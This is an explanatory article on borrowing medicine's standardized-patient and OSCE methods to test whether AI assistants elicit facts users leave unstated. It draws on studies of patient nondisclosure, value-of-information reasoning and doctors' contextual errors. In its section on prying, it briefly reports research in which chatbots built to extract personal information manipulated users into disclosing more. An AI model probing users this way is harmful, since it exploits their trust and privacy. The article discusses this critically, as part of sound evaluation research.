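# Standardized patient methods for testing whether AI assistants uncover what users hold back

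## What a standardized patient is and why AI testers would use one

A standardized patient is a person trained to present one scripted medical case in the same way to every student or doctor who takes an examination. The script contains an opening complaint, further facts, and rules for which of those facts the patient reveals only if the examinee asks. Medical schools have used the method since the 1960s to test whether future doctors can interview a patient, a skill that written exams measure poorly. Users of AI assistants often make requests where the right answer depends on something they have not mentioned, and some researchers now use the medical method to test whether an assistant will uncover it.

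Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a friendly resignation letter with two weeks' notice. The user's employer sponsors their visa, and the user has not thought about what happens to it when the job ends. An assistant can write an excellent letter and still leave the user worse off. The easy way to test how well assistants handle such a request is to put the letter, the job and the visa in the prompt. If an assistant then brings up the visa, the tester learns that it knows visas matter, but not whether it would have asked about the visa if the prompt had left it out.

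Doctors can be much less likely to reach the right diagnosis when they have to ask for the relevant findings than when they are given them. Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues (2000), in *Teaching Diagnostic Skills*, gave one of two real cases to each of 155 medical students, residents and general internists (specialists in adult medicine). One case was a 26-year-old man who coughed up blood because testicular cancer had spread to his lungs. Some participants read a summary with all the relevant findings and named a diagnosis. The others got only the complaint, such as "coughing up blood", and wrote down what else they wanted to know, one request at a time, while an investigator answered each request from the patient's chart. Of those who read a summary, 72% got the diagnosis right, compared with 44% of those who started with only the complaint. Among the internists, all 21 who read a summary were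 right, compared with 23 of the 39 who had to ask.

For the man with the cough, participants who had to ask for information collected 19 findings on average, compared with 12 in the summary, but still missed some of the ones that mattered. In the other case, a woman whose cough came from chronic sinusitis, they asked for an average of 2.4 of the five critical findings. Lack of knowledge can't explain this for the internists, since internists who were given the summary solved every case. But two cases are very few, and the 41-point gap among internists is probably too large, because some of them "admitted" the man to hospital or "referred" the woman to a specialist instead of pursuing a diagnosis. They lost the mark for this, although it is sensible medicine.

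### From one actor to national examinations

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, had noticed that almost nobody watched medical students examine patients, so their errors could persist. The idea of using an actor came partly from an incident in a neurology examination. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, a candidate was rough and hostile, and the patient took revenge by moving an abnormal foot reflex from one side of his body to the other. Barrows reasoned that if a patient could change his physical signs at will, a healthy person could learn to produce them.

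In 1963 Barrows coached an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams learned to simulate the paralysis, reflexes, blind eye and anxious manner of a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. Barrows also gave her a checklist of specific actions, on which she marked whether each student had done them. He and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed research in medical education at the university, described the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Many colleagues hated it. One comment was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and medical schools around the country complained to the dean.

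The later name, "standardized patient", emphasizes consistency. Boulet, Smee and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions* that examinees who ask the actor the same questions get the same history. The physical findings must also stay the same from one actor to another.

Even with fixed cases, an examination is not fair if each student meets only a couple of patients. In the traditional clinical examination, a pair of examiners tested a student on a few patients, and much depended on which patients the student got. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland published an alternative in which students rotated through many short stations. A student might have five minutes to take a history from a breathless patient, then move on and answer questions about what they had found, with no chance to go back and fill the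 gaps. This became the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Many accounts date the OSCE to 1975, but Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, calls the 1975 paper a preliminary report and places the first examination under the new name in Dundee in June 1977. More than a hundred final-year students went through 20 stations that morning. The name first appeared in print in 1979. Gleeson was at the 1977 examination and says he coined the name, so he has firsthand knowledge but also a personal stake in the account.

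Licensing bodies began using standardized patients later. According to Boulet and colleagues, Canadian licensing authorities received so many complaints about doctors in the late 1980s that they began to call for a test of clinical and communication skills in addition to the existing written exam. The Canadian examination started in 1992 with 20 stations and 401 candidates. A similar test for foreign graduates who wanted to train in the United States followed in 1998. In June 2004, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) added Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS) for both American students and foreign graduates. Candidates met 12 actors for up to 15 minutes each and had 10 minutes after each meeting to write up their findings. In just under four years, the program ran more than 120,000 examinations, which included over 1.4 million meetings between a candidate and an actor.

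Step 2 CS no longer exists. Its sponsors suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to build a better version for video within 12 to 18 months. On 26 January 2021, USMLE (2021) announced that this work would stop and that there were no plans to bring the examination back. In a USMLE (2021) podcast on the decision, two of the officials responsible mentioned the fees, the travel to a handful of test cities, unreliable connections, and the difficulty of supervising candidates remotely and giving everyone equal access. One of them said there was "no one single factor". A commentary in the journal *Academic Medicine*, *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021), adds changes in medical training and practice to these reasons. AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* notes that the examination also duplicated the OSCEs medical schools already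 ran, though those were of uneven quality.

Nobody in these accounts argues that actors are a bad way to measure interviewing. An examination's sponsors might be reluctant to say so, but other institutions have kept the format. In June 2024, Hannover Medical School in Germany tested 278 students at eight stations each. *Feasibility and implementation of a final year Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes the examination as workable but demanding for staff.

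### Why a list of options spoils the test

Actors, rooms and examiners are expensive, and medicine had a cheaper alternative on paper. In a "patient management problem", the examinee reads the opening complaint, then chooses from a printed list of questions, examinations and tests, and each choice reveals its result. This appears to test the same skill as an encounter with an actor, because the examinee has to uncover facts that start out hidden.

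A paper case that lists the possible questions gives them away. For *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, Norman and Feightner (1981) wrote four clinical problems, each both on paper and for an actor. Sixty-five final-year students each did one problem in each format in the second week of a clerkship and another in each format in the seventh. On paper, the students gathered 20 to 150% more information in every part of the problem: history, physical examination, tests and treatment. Differences between formats and between cases also explained more of the variation in the results than consistent differences between students did, which is a drawback in an examination meant to tell students apart.

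This effect is usually called cueing. A student who would never have thought to ask about recent travel sees "recent travel" on the list and ticks it. Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, concluded, as most of the field had by then, that the test should be an open interview without cues, because doctors in a real consultation have to decide for themselves what to ask. They added that written simulations leave out observing and getting on with the patient. Cueing is the more serious fault when testing AI assistants, because it inflates scores on the skill the test is supposed to measure.

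An AI test can cue the assistant in the same way. Multiple-choice questions do this openly, as does a prompt that mentions the visa. A prompt that warns the assistant that the user may have left something out is a subtler cue. An assistant's behavior under these prompts is a poor guide to how it handles a bare request for a letter. In the evidence so far, assistants tend to answer such requests without asking questions.

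### The same parts in a test of an AI assistant

The method can also be used outside medicine. Vu and Barrows wrote in 1994 that the same training could produce a standardized client, customer, parent, judge or student. In one of their examples, actors play pupils in academic difficulty so that an examiner can watch whether a teacher works out what is wrong. They thought the technique suited any profession in which people have to determine for themselves what a situation calls for, do it, and deal well with the person in front of them. Users want much the same from a general-purpose assistant.

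The main change is that software takes over the human roles. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the user in a test conversation. A model judge is a language model that scores the conversation afterwards. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI systems that talk to patients. The test is explicitly based on standardized patients and the OSCE, and its parts correspond closely to theirs.

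| Clinical examination | Test of an AI assistant | In the test by Fajardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student or doctor | The assistant | One of nine language models, told to act as a doctor |
| Actor | Simulated user | A language model with a patient's memories and moods |
| Case script | Prompt for the simulated user | An invented health record, turned into memories |
| Examiner | Model judge | Language models that score up to 105 aspects from 1 to 4 |
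| Station | Test conversation | One consultation of at most 50 messages |

AI tests do not copy the medical exam exactly. In Step 2 CS, the actors who played patients also did most of the scoring, and physicians marked only the written notes. AI tests usually separate acting from scoring. In CRAFT-MD, a test that researchers at Harvard and Stanford published in January 2025, one model plays the patient, another grades the diagnosis, and human experts then review the conversations, according to Harvard Medical School. A chat assistant also cannot see that a user looks frightened, so any hints in the case must be in the words.

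Testers can give an AI assistant the same case many times. A medical student who has met Patty Dugger once knows about the blind eye, so a second attempt would mostly test memory. A language model that starts a fresh conversation, with no stored notes from earlier ones, meets the case as if for the first time. Its replies also vary by chance, so a tester learns more about its habits if it asks about the visa in 19 of 20 conversations than if it asks in a single one, which may be luck. For this reason, Fajardo and colleagues ran each of their 366 simulated patients up to three times with each model, for a total of 7,097 conversations. A medical examiner normally sees one performance per case and can't tell whether a student who did badly lacks the skill or had a bad day.

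A simulated user also takes far less human work than an actor. The Canadian licensing examination trained more than 500 actors for its spring sitting and recruited about twice as many for the autumn. According to figures reported by Harvard Medical School, the CRAFT-MD system got through 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 or 16 hours of expert time. The CRAFT-MD researchers estimate that doing the same work with people would take 500 hours of acting and about 650 hours of expert marking. They built the system they are comparing, but their estimate allows only three minutes of acting per conversation, which if anything understates the time people would need. With simulated users, a developer can repeat the whole examination after every change to an assistant, while Fajardo and colleagues argue that with human actors it would remain an occasional audit.

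Test conversations with an AI assistant are easy to run, but good cases are still hard to write. Someone who knows the field has to decide what the user is holding back, why it matters and what a good question would sound like. Boulet and colleagues describe writing sound cases as a continuing task that takes considerable time and effort. Running one case many times doesn't replace this work. A thousand runs of the resignation letter measure very precisely how an assistant handles that letter, but the result may not carry over to other cases. Doctors, at least, often do well on one case and badly on the next.

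## What it means for a user's intent to be hidden

The user with the resignation letter wants to leave a job and presumably also wants to stay in the country. Only the first of these goals is in the message. Short messages leave out a great deal, though, and most of it doesn't matter or is easy to get. A case writer therefore needs a definition that picks out facts like the visa. A goal, constraint or circumstance is hidden if it meets four conditions:

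- It is already true of the user when the conversation starts.
- The user has not mentioned it, and the request reads as complete without it.
- Knowing it would change what the assistant should do for this user.
- The user would share it in reply to a suitable question.

A user's intent can be hidden even if the user isn't trying to conceal it. Hunziker, Schläpfer and colleagues (2011) similarly use "hidden agenda" for relevant information that a patient has withheld, intentionally or not, in *Open and hidden agendas of "asymptomatic" patients who request check-up exams*.

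Some definitions from AI research are wider. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) defines a stated goal as misaligned with the true one if some series of actions would achieve everything the user asked for and still miss something the user wants. In the paper's example, a user tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead empties the checking account immediately, which leads to overdraft fees. This definition covers the visa, but also the choice of card, which the user would have named at once if the chatbot had asked how to pay.

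An assistant can also act on some unstated wishes without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether an assistant can infer such wishes from context. In one example, a user turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment and may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. Most people would want the same exception, so a guess is fairly safe, whereas an assistant can't guess from a request for a letter that the user needs it for a visa.

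### Four things that are easy to confuse with it

Some requests are ambiguous because the user means one thing but the words allow several. Said on a Monday, "move my meeting with Sam to next Friday" could refer to either of two dates. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this "encoding ambiguity" because it arises when the speaker puts the meaning into words. The assistant should ask which Friday the user means, or pick one and state the date so the user can object.

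Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget has simply left out a detail. The omission is obvious, and the user will gladly give the budget if asked. A good assistant asks for it or suggests a laptop at each of several prices, and neither takes any skill at drawing people out.

A user may also not have formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a novice hiker who wants boots but doesn't know that tread depth affects which terrain is safe, so asking how deep the tread should be is useless. In the paper's study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. For each one, they could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. Participants then gave a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75%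 after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so these figures don't measure how firm the new preferences were. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) notes that when users start with no direction, the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. A good assistant would show the hiker several different boots and explain how they differ before asking for a preference.

Finally, the user may have decided to keep a fact private. Suppose someone wants an email asking for Thursday afternoon off and prefers not to mention that they have an appointment at a fertility clinic. The assistant can write a good email without knowing this, so it should not ask why they need the time off.

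Privacy is the hardest of the four to separate from hidden intent. People who withhold something from one questioner may tell another, or may tell the same one if that questioner explains why they are asking. Whether a fact is private or just hidden can therefore depend on how the assistant asks and why the user is silent.

### Why people hold back

The best figures on how often people withhold information come from medicine. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as not exercising or not taking a prescription as instructed. In a sample of online workers with an average age of 36, 81.1% had done so, compared with 61.4% in a second sample aged 50 and over. People most often withheld that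 they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (45.7% of the first sample and 31.4% of the second) or didn't understand the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%).

| Reason for not telling the clinician | Online workers | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to be judged or lectured | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how bad the behavior is | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
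| Did not want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |

These percentages are shares of the things withheld. The headline figures cover a lifetime of appointments, so they don't mean that four in five patients hold something back at any given visit. The survey covered only things people had *avoided* saying. Someone who never realized there was anything to say, like the user with the visa, would have answered no, so the survey probably understates how often people fail to see that a fact matters.

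Hunziker and colleagues came closer to counting both kinds of silence at a single visit. They filmed 66 patients at a hospital clinic in Basel who had asked for a check-up and had denied having any symptoms when they booked. At the visit, 59 mentioned symptoms without prompting, 4.2 on average. Two researchers then searched the recordings for remarks or gestures that suggested an unspoken worry and found some in 39 patients. Of these, 33 came back for a second appointment, where a team member asked about what the researchers had noticed. Twenty-three confirmed an unstated concern or reason for coming. Some feared cancer or HIV, and others had psychosocial troubles.

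That is about one patient in three, and the true share could well be higher, because the team only asked about worries that left some trace on film. On the other hand, people who book a check-up while denying any symptoms may be unusually likely to have something on their minds. But patients also held back in a British study of ordinary appointments. In *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations*, Barry, Bradley and colleagues asked 35 patients what they wanted before they saw the doctor, and only four went on to voice all of it.

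People also leave things out because they assume the listener already knows them. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, attribute many incomplete requests to this "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. They found that more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant lacked critical information. This count includes ordinary omitted details, so it doesn't measure how often users have hidden facts.

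Applying the medical rates to AI assistants would be a mistake, because a chatbot has no other patients waiting and some users find it easier to talk to than a person. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student reported telling ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to disclose sensitive facts when they believed the chatbot needed them for the task. Both are small studies of students. If the pattern holds more widely, embarrassment would matter less with an assistant than with a doctor, and a larger share of what users leave out would be facts they don't realize matter.

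### How two benchmarks sort what is missing

Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) divide up missing information quite differently. Han, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConceal*, built 300 cases from an online forum where medical professionals answer health questions. Each simulated patient has concerns that the doctor, human or AI, can't see in the chart. Han and colleagues worked with clinicians to sort these concerns into four kinds:

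- **Misinformation or misconceptions** are false beliefs that affect decisions about care. A patient might refuse an inhaler because she thinks it is addictive.
- **Emotional discomfort or fear** includes anxiety, shame and stigma, as when a man puts off a bowel examination because the idea embarrasses him.
- **Communication barriers** arise when a patient can't follow the doctor's explanation or has trouble putting a worry into words, perhaps because they don't share a first language.
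- **Financial or insurance-related concerns** cover the cost of treatment and also transport and lost work. In one case, a person with a knee injury lives on a remote island and can't easily get to a specialist.

These categories overlap, since some describe the concern and others describe what keeps the patient from voicing it. A patient could fear an operation because of a misconception and keep quiet because of poor English. Misconceptions are particularly hard to elicit. The patient who thinks inhalers are addictive regards this as a fact, so if a doctor asks "is anything worrying you?", she may honestly say no. Asking what she has heard about inhalers would work better.

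Han and colleagues also distinguish elicitation from extraction, which means collecting facts that a patient would readily give to anyone who asked. Most of the information missing from requests in VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, is the kind a user would readily give. They started with 4,930 complete requests from real users and broke each into intents (what the user wants done) and details (how to do it). The average request had 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. They then removed information in two steps. For example, one request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications. The "intent-vague" version keeps the bullet points and the focus but replaces "summarize" with "work on". The "fully vague" version is just "Help me work on this article".

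Anyone who reads that last request can see that something is missing. An assistant could learn to ask about every visible gap, do very well on VagueBench, and still write the resignation letter without asking anything, because the request for the letter seems complete. Some of the details VagueBench removes come closer to hidden intent. For example, a request to summarize an article sounds complete even if the user only cares about the economics. But VagueBench's simulated user reveals a missing detail in response to any question that matches it, while MedConceal's patients require more skillful questioning.

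### What a question is worth

Even when a fact meets all four conditions, asking about it may not be worth the user's time. Decision theorists measure the worth of a question by how much better the user can expect to do with the answer than without it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write this as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

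Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is what the assistant might produce, and *U* is how good *y* is for the user. The first term is the best expected outcome after asking, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best expected outcome without asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also subtract an amount *c* for the user's time and effort, and their assistant asks only if the result is positive.

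In the resignation letter example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the user's right to stay depends on the job, and that the assistant has two options, each scored from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Visa does not depend on the job (90%) | Visa depends on the job (10%) | Expected score now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with two weeks' notice | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Letter with the date left open, and advice to check the visa first | 80 | 90 | 81 |

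If the assistant doesn't ask, it should write the ordinary letter, with an expected score of 90. If it asks, it can choose the right letter in either case, and the expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99. Asking therefore adds 9 points, or 7 after subtracting 2 points for the user's effort in reading and answering the question. If the chance that the user needs the other letter were 1% instead of 10%, asking would add only 0.9 points before that subtraction, and the assistant should just write the ordinary letter. With these scores, asking is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 2.2%.

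High stakes can thus justify asking about something unlikely. Dong and colleagues build this into one of their tests by giving 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. But *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if no possible answer would change what the assistant believes, may do or would choose to do. Asking which company the user works for, just to be thorough, would probably have no information value.

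Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its calculation and finds that asking often has no advantage when corrections are easy. In the example, suppose a user with a visa problem always noticed that the ordinary letter was wrong, and getting it fixed took 5 points off the score. Writing the letter immediately would then score 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 85 = 98.5, against 97 for asking first. Acting first works well for laptops and Fridays, but it fails for the visa because the user in fact sees nothing wrong with the letter and sends it.

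The formula also has a serious weakness for hidden intent, because the assistant has to supply the 10% itself. In the systems built by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model estimates these probabilities. If the model doesn't include visas among the possibilities, their probability is effectively zero, and so is the calculated value of asking about them. The calculation can identify which of the assistant's candidate questions is worth asking, but coming up with the right question is a large part of the skill that a standardized user would test.

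### Three hard cases

Suppose a user wants help finding an apartment with a one-month lease. The assistant asks why the lease has to be so short, and the user would rather not say. By the definition above, the reason is private. Asking again could help, because people often stay silent for fear of being judged, and a little reassurance might remove that fear. The user may also not see why the reason matters. Someone leaving a violent partner, for example, might need an address that doesn't appear in public records, and the assistant can't help with that unless it knows. But a user who has just refused will probably refuse again, so a second request has a lower expected value than the first and is more annoying. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to say once what the answer would affect, perhaps by mentioning that it can also look for ways to keep the address confidential, and then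 to find the apartment.

Harmful purposes are harder to fit into the definition. A user might ask how to see the location of another person's phone without mentioning that it belongs to an ex-partner who has moved away to escape them. The unstated purpose should certainly change the response, but not for the user's benefit. A definition that counts only the user's interests gives the wrong result here, so the assistant has to count the ex-partner's interests too.

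Asking about a user's purpose may achieve little. If everyone with a bad purpose claims to be looking for their own lost phone, their answers look just like those of honest users. The assistant learns nothing, and honest users have had to answer a question that may have sounded like an accusation. Asking is more useful if some people with a bad purpose tell the truth, as they may well do if they think they are in the right. It is also more useful if honest users need different help depending on their situation. On balance, the assistant should decide mainly by considering what its answer would enable the people who might plausibly send that message to do. Testers should probably score such cases separately, because an assistant may handle them well without eliciting anything.

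The third user asks how to find a new home for a dog and how to leave passwords in order so that "nobody has any trouble afterward". This user could be moving abroad, or could be planning suicide and might well not say so. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, used the same two samples as the earlier survey and found that 37.8% and 37.0% of those who had been suicidal had at some point kept it from a clinician. Across the four threats they studied (suicidality, depression, abuse and sexual assault), embarrassment was the most common reason for not telling a clinician, and over half of the reports mentioned not wanting to face a difficult next step such as therapy.

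The assistant should ask plainly and kindly whether the user is thinking about suicide. Most people who rehome a dog are in no danger, and a clumsy question could make someone who is already ashamed withdraw further, but the reasons for asking are much stronger. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds and perhaps irritates the user, while a user who isn't asked could die, so even a small chance of that is enough reason to ask. Given the figures on nondisclosure, the assistant should also not treat "no" as settling the matter, and should mention where help is available whatever the user answers.

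### When asking becomes prying

All of this assumes that the assistant is on the user's side, but the same skills also work for one that isn't. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) compared ordinary chatbots with ones designed to extract personal information, and the latter obtained significantly more. Warmth also seems to make users disclose more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem. A user's willingness to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that the question was fair.

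The usual reply is that an assistant should ask only for what it needs. Zhang and colleagues reward their model only for information that the final answer requires. They also recommend that companies limit what an assistant may ask about, audit questions on sensitive subjects, and give users a clear way to decline. These are good rules, but "need" can be interpreted broadly, because almost anything about a person could be relevant to advice on their health or money. If students disclose sensitive facts because they think the task requires them, an assistant can get those facts by exaggerating what the task requires.

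A better reply is to include the burden of disclosure in *c*. Dong and colleagues count only the user's time and effort, but a developer could also include the discomfort of revealing something and the risk that it leaks. In the resignation example, the question about the visa was worth 9 points, so the assistant should not ask it if the user would rate the burden of discussing their immigration status with a chatbot at 10. It can still add a line under the letter advising anyone whose visa depends on their job to check the rules before resigning, which warns the user without requiring them to reveal anything.

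## Noticing a clue, asking about it and using the answer

Suppose the user who wants a resignation letter adds, "It'll be strange to leave, since I moved here for this job." The remark is a clue that the user may be on a work visa. An assistant might ignore it, or say something kind about it and write the letter. Or it might ask whether the user's right to stay depends on the job, learn that it does, and still write the same letter. The user is equally badly off each time, but the fault to fix is different, and a developer can't tell from the letter alone which one it is.

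Since the mid-2000s, a group led by the physician Saul Weiner at the University of Illinois at Chicago has measured where doctors go wrong in this sequence. The group calls the resulting mistake a contextual error, meaning a plan of care that is wrong because the doctor overlooked something in the patient's circumstances or behavior. If a man's asthma has worsened because he can't afford his inhaler, prescribing a higher dose of the same drug is a contextual error, although it would be good treatment for an insured man with the same symptoms. A biomedical error comes from overlooking something about the illness itself.

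### Two clues in every visit

For their main experiment, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care*, sent actors on unannounced visits to 111 internists at 14 practices. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study of decision making and knew that actors would come at some point, but nobody told them which patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded the conversations. They made 399 visits in total, and 92 of the doctors saw all four cases, each in a different variant.

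One case is a 42-year-old man whose asthma has worsened although he has a low-dose steroid inhaler. He gives two clues in every visit. He says he sometimes wakes at night wheezing or coughing, which could be a sign of acid reflux. He also says, "Things have been tough since I lost my job," which could mean that he can no longer pay for the inhaler. His answers to questions about these remarks depend on the variant of the case. The last column of the table below covers all four cases.

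| Variant | If asked about reflux | If asked about money | Right plan | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated | No other symptoms | His wife's insurance covers him | Stronger asthma treatment | 73% |
| Biomedical | Several symptoms of reflux | His wife's insurance covers him | Treatment for reflux | 38% |
| Contextual | No other symptoms | He can't afford to use the inhaler daily | A cheaper inhaler | 22% |
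| Combined | Several symptoms of reflux | He can't afford to use the inhaler daily | Both of these changes | 9% |

Doctors probed 63% of the biomedical clues and 51% of the contextual ones. The standard for a probe was low. "How has it been tough for you?" counted, as did a direct question about affording the medication. "I'm sorry to hear that" did not count, since an assistant could easily say it in every conversation without learning anything about the user.

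Probing was usually necessary for an error-free plan, but it often wasn't enough. *Contextual Errors Lead to Avoidable Cost* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009), an interim analysis of 98 of the doctors, reports that when there was a complication, doctors elicited it 70% of the time if it was biomedical and 69% if it was contextual. Yet only 29% of plans were appropriate in cases with one biomedical complication, and 15% in cases with one contextual complication. Even if every appropriate plan came from a doctor who had elicited the complication, only about two in five doctors who elicited a biomedical complication acted on it correctly, and about one in five who elicited a contextual one. In the final results, 22% of plans for contextual cases were appropriate, rather than 15%.

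Most of the doctors' trouble probably arose in the conversation, as it did for the internists in the experiment by Nendaz and colleagues, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Before the experiment, 16 other doctors had read the scripts with all the contextual facts revealed. The researchers revised the cases until doctors who independently read the same variant agreed on a plan and doctors who read different variants chose different plans. This process guaranteed eventual agreement, but the agreement still shows that the right plan was clear to a practicing doctor who had the facts on paper.

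Weiner and colleagues note that they used only four scenarios and that every visit gave the doctor a chance to make an error. The 22% therefore applies only to visits where there is something to miss, and does not mean that 78% of ordinary appointments go badly. Weiner has since estimated that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters. An AI test in which every user has a hidden fact will overstate everyday failures unless the tester also estimates how often real users have a hidden fact.

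### Why some clues should lead nowhere

In the uncomplicated variant, a doctor who asks good questions finds nothing. Without these visits, an examinee could score well by assuming the worst. A doctor who assumed every patient was short of money, and prescribed the cheaper inhaler without asking, would get every contextual visit right but would be right in only one of the four variants. A doctor who always strengthened the asthma treatment or always treated reflux would also be right in only one. To get all four right by matching the plan to the patient, a doctor has to ask about both clues and use the answers.

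In the harmless variant of the resignation letter case, the user moved for the job from another city in the same country. An assistant that always assumes a visa problem will wrongly warn this user that resigning could end their right to stay. If every user in the test had a sponsored visa, evaluators couldn't tell whether the assistant had noticed a clue or just assumed the problem.

A doctor or an assistant can still cheat by covering every possibility. In the 2010 experiment, appropriate care meant avoiding particular errors, so a doctor who strengthened the asthma treatment, treated reflux and switched to a cheap inhaler might have passed in several variants. The downsides of unnecessary treatment discourage this in medicine, but an assistant can add warnings about visas, health insurance, stock options and non-compete clauses to every letter with almost no effort. One line about visas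 can help, but a page of warnings makes the relevant one hard to find. Testers should also mark an answer down for changes the user didn't need.

The uncomplicated variant also provides a baseline. Doctors made errors in 27% of those visits, where neither clue meant anything, so some of the errors in the other variants would probably have happened without a hidden complication. The fall in error-free visits from 73% to 22% is therefore a better measure of the harm from the contextual complication than the 22% alone.

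Harmless clues are also realistic. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 4,496 visits that real patients recorded at six Veterans Affairs medical centers. Clinicians probed 3,768 clues and found no relevant circumstance behind 43% of them. The four-variant design comes close to that rate, because each clue is harmless in half of the variants.

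A probe can also reveal that the patient has already thought the matter through. *Content Coding for Contextualization of Care ("4C") Training and Coding Manual* (Weiner, Ashley and colleagues, 2012) contrasts two patients who refuse a colonoscopy. One has lost insurance coverage and can't pay, which the doctor may be able to help with. The other has decided, given age and other illnesses, that treatment would not be an option whatever the examination found, an informed preference that the doctor should respect. Doctors themselves confuse circumstances with preferences. Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *On paper it was a surgical success*, interviewed 18 Dutch specialists about how patients' circumstances affect care, and 11 of the 45 cases the specialists described were really about preferences.

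An AI test could include a fifth variant for this, in which the user's visa does depend on the job, but the user has read the rules and is moving home next month. The assistant should write the ordinary letter. An assistant that still leaves the date open and recommends a lawyer has reacted to the word "visa" and ignored the rest of the answer.

### Knowing a fact and not using it

Some of the clearest evidence that asking about a clue and using the answer are separate skills comes from an earlier pilot. In *Evaluating Physician Performance at Individualizing Care*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2007) tested 54 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) on three cases, each with four variants. The residents made biomedical errors (57%) and contextual errors (60%) at similar rates. *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a summary of the pilot,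 shows that the causes differed. Every biomedical error happened because the resident had never elicited the critical fact, but this was true of only 44% of contextual errors. In the other 56%, the resident had elicited the fact and then made a plan that didn't take it into account.

Perhaps doctors see a symptom as part of the problem they have to solve and a lost job as background. The pilot can't confirm this, and three cases are too few to show that the split holds generally. An assistant might have a similar weakness for another reason, such as settling on a draft before the user has answered, and a tester who counted only good questions would miss it.

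Doctors seeing real patients also often fail to ask about clues or use the answers. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, had patients carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 residents. The researchers found 548 clues in the recordings and medical records, and the residents asked about 32% of them. They asked about 47% of the clues that a patient wasn't taking medication, but only 17% of those about missed appointments. Patients revealed 208 relevant circumstances, either when asked or unprompted, and the residents adapted the plan to 59% of these.

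The larger program allows a rough estimate of how many relevant circumstances are lost at each step. Clinicians left 3,092 of 6,860 clues unprobed. If those clues concealed a relevant circumstance as often as the probed ones did (57% of the time), they concealed about 1,780. Patients volunteered 821 of these, so around 950 never came out. Of the 2,985 circumstances that did come out, through probes or unprompted, clinicians failed to address 865. By this estimate, clinicians missed about as many circumstances by not asking as by not using what they heard. The figure of 950 is probably too high, because clinicians presumably ask about the clues that look most serious.

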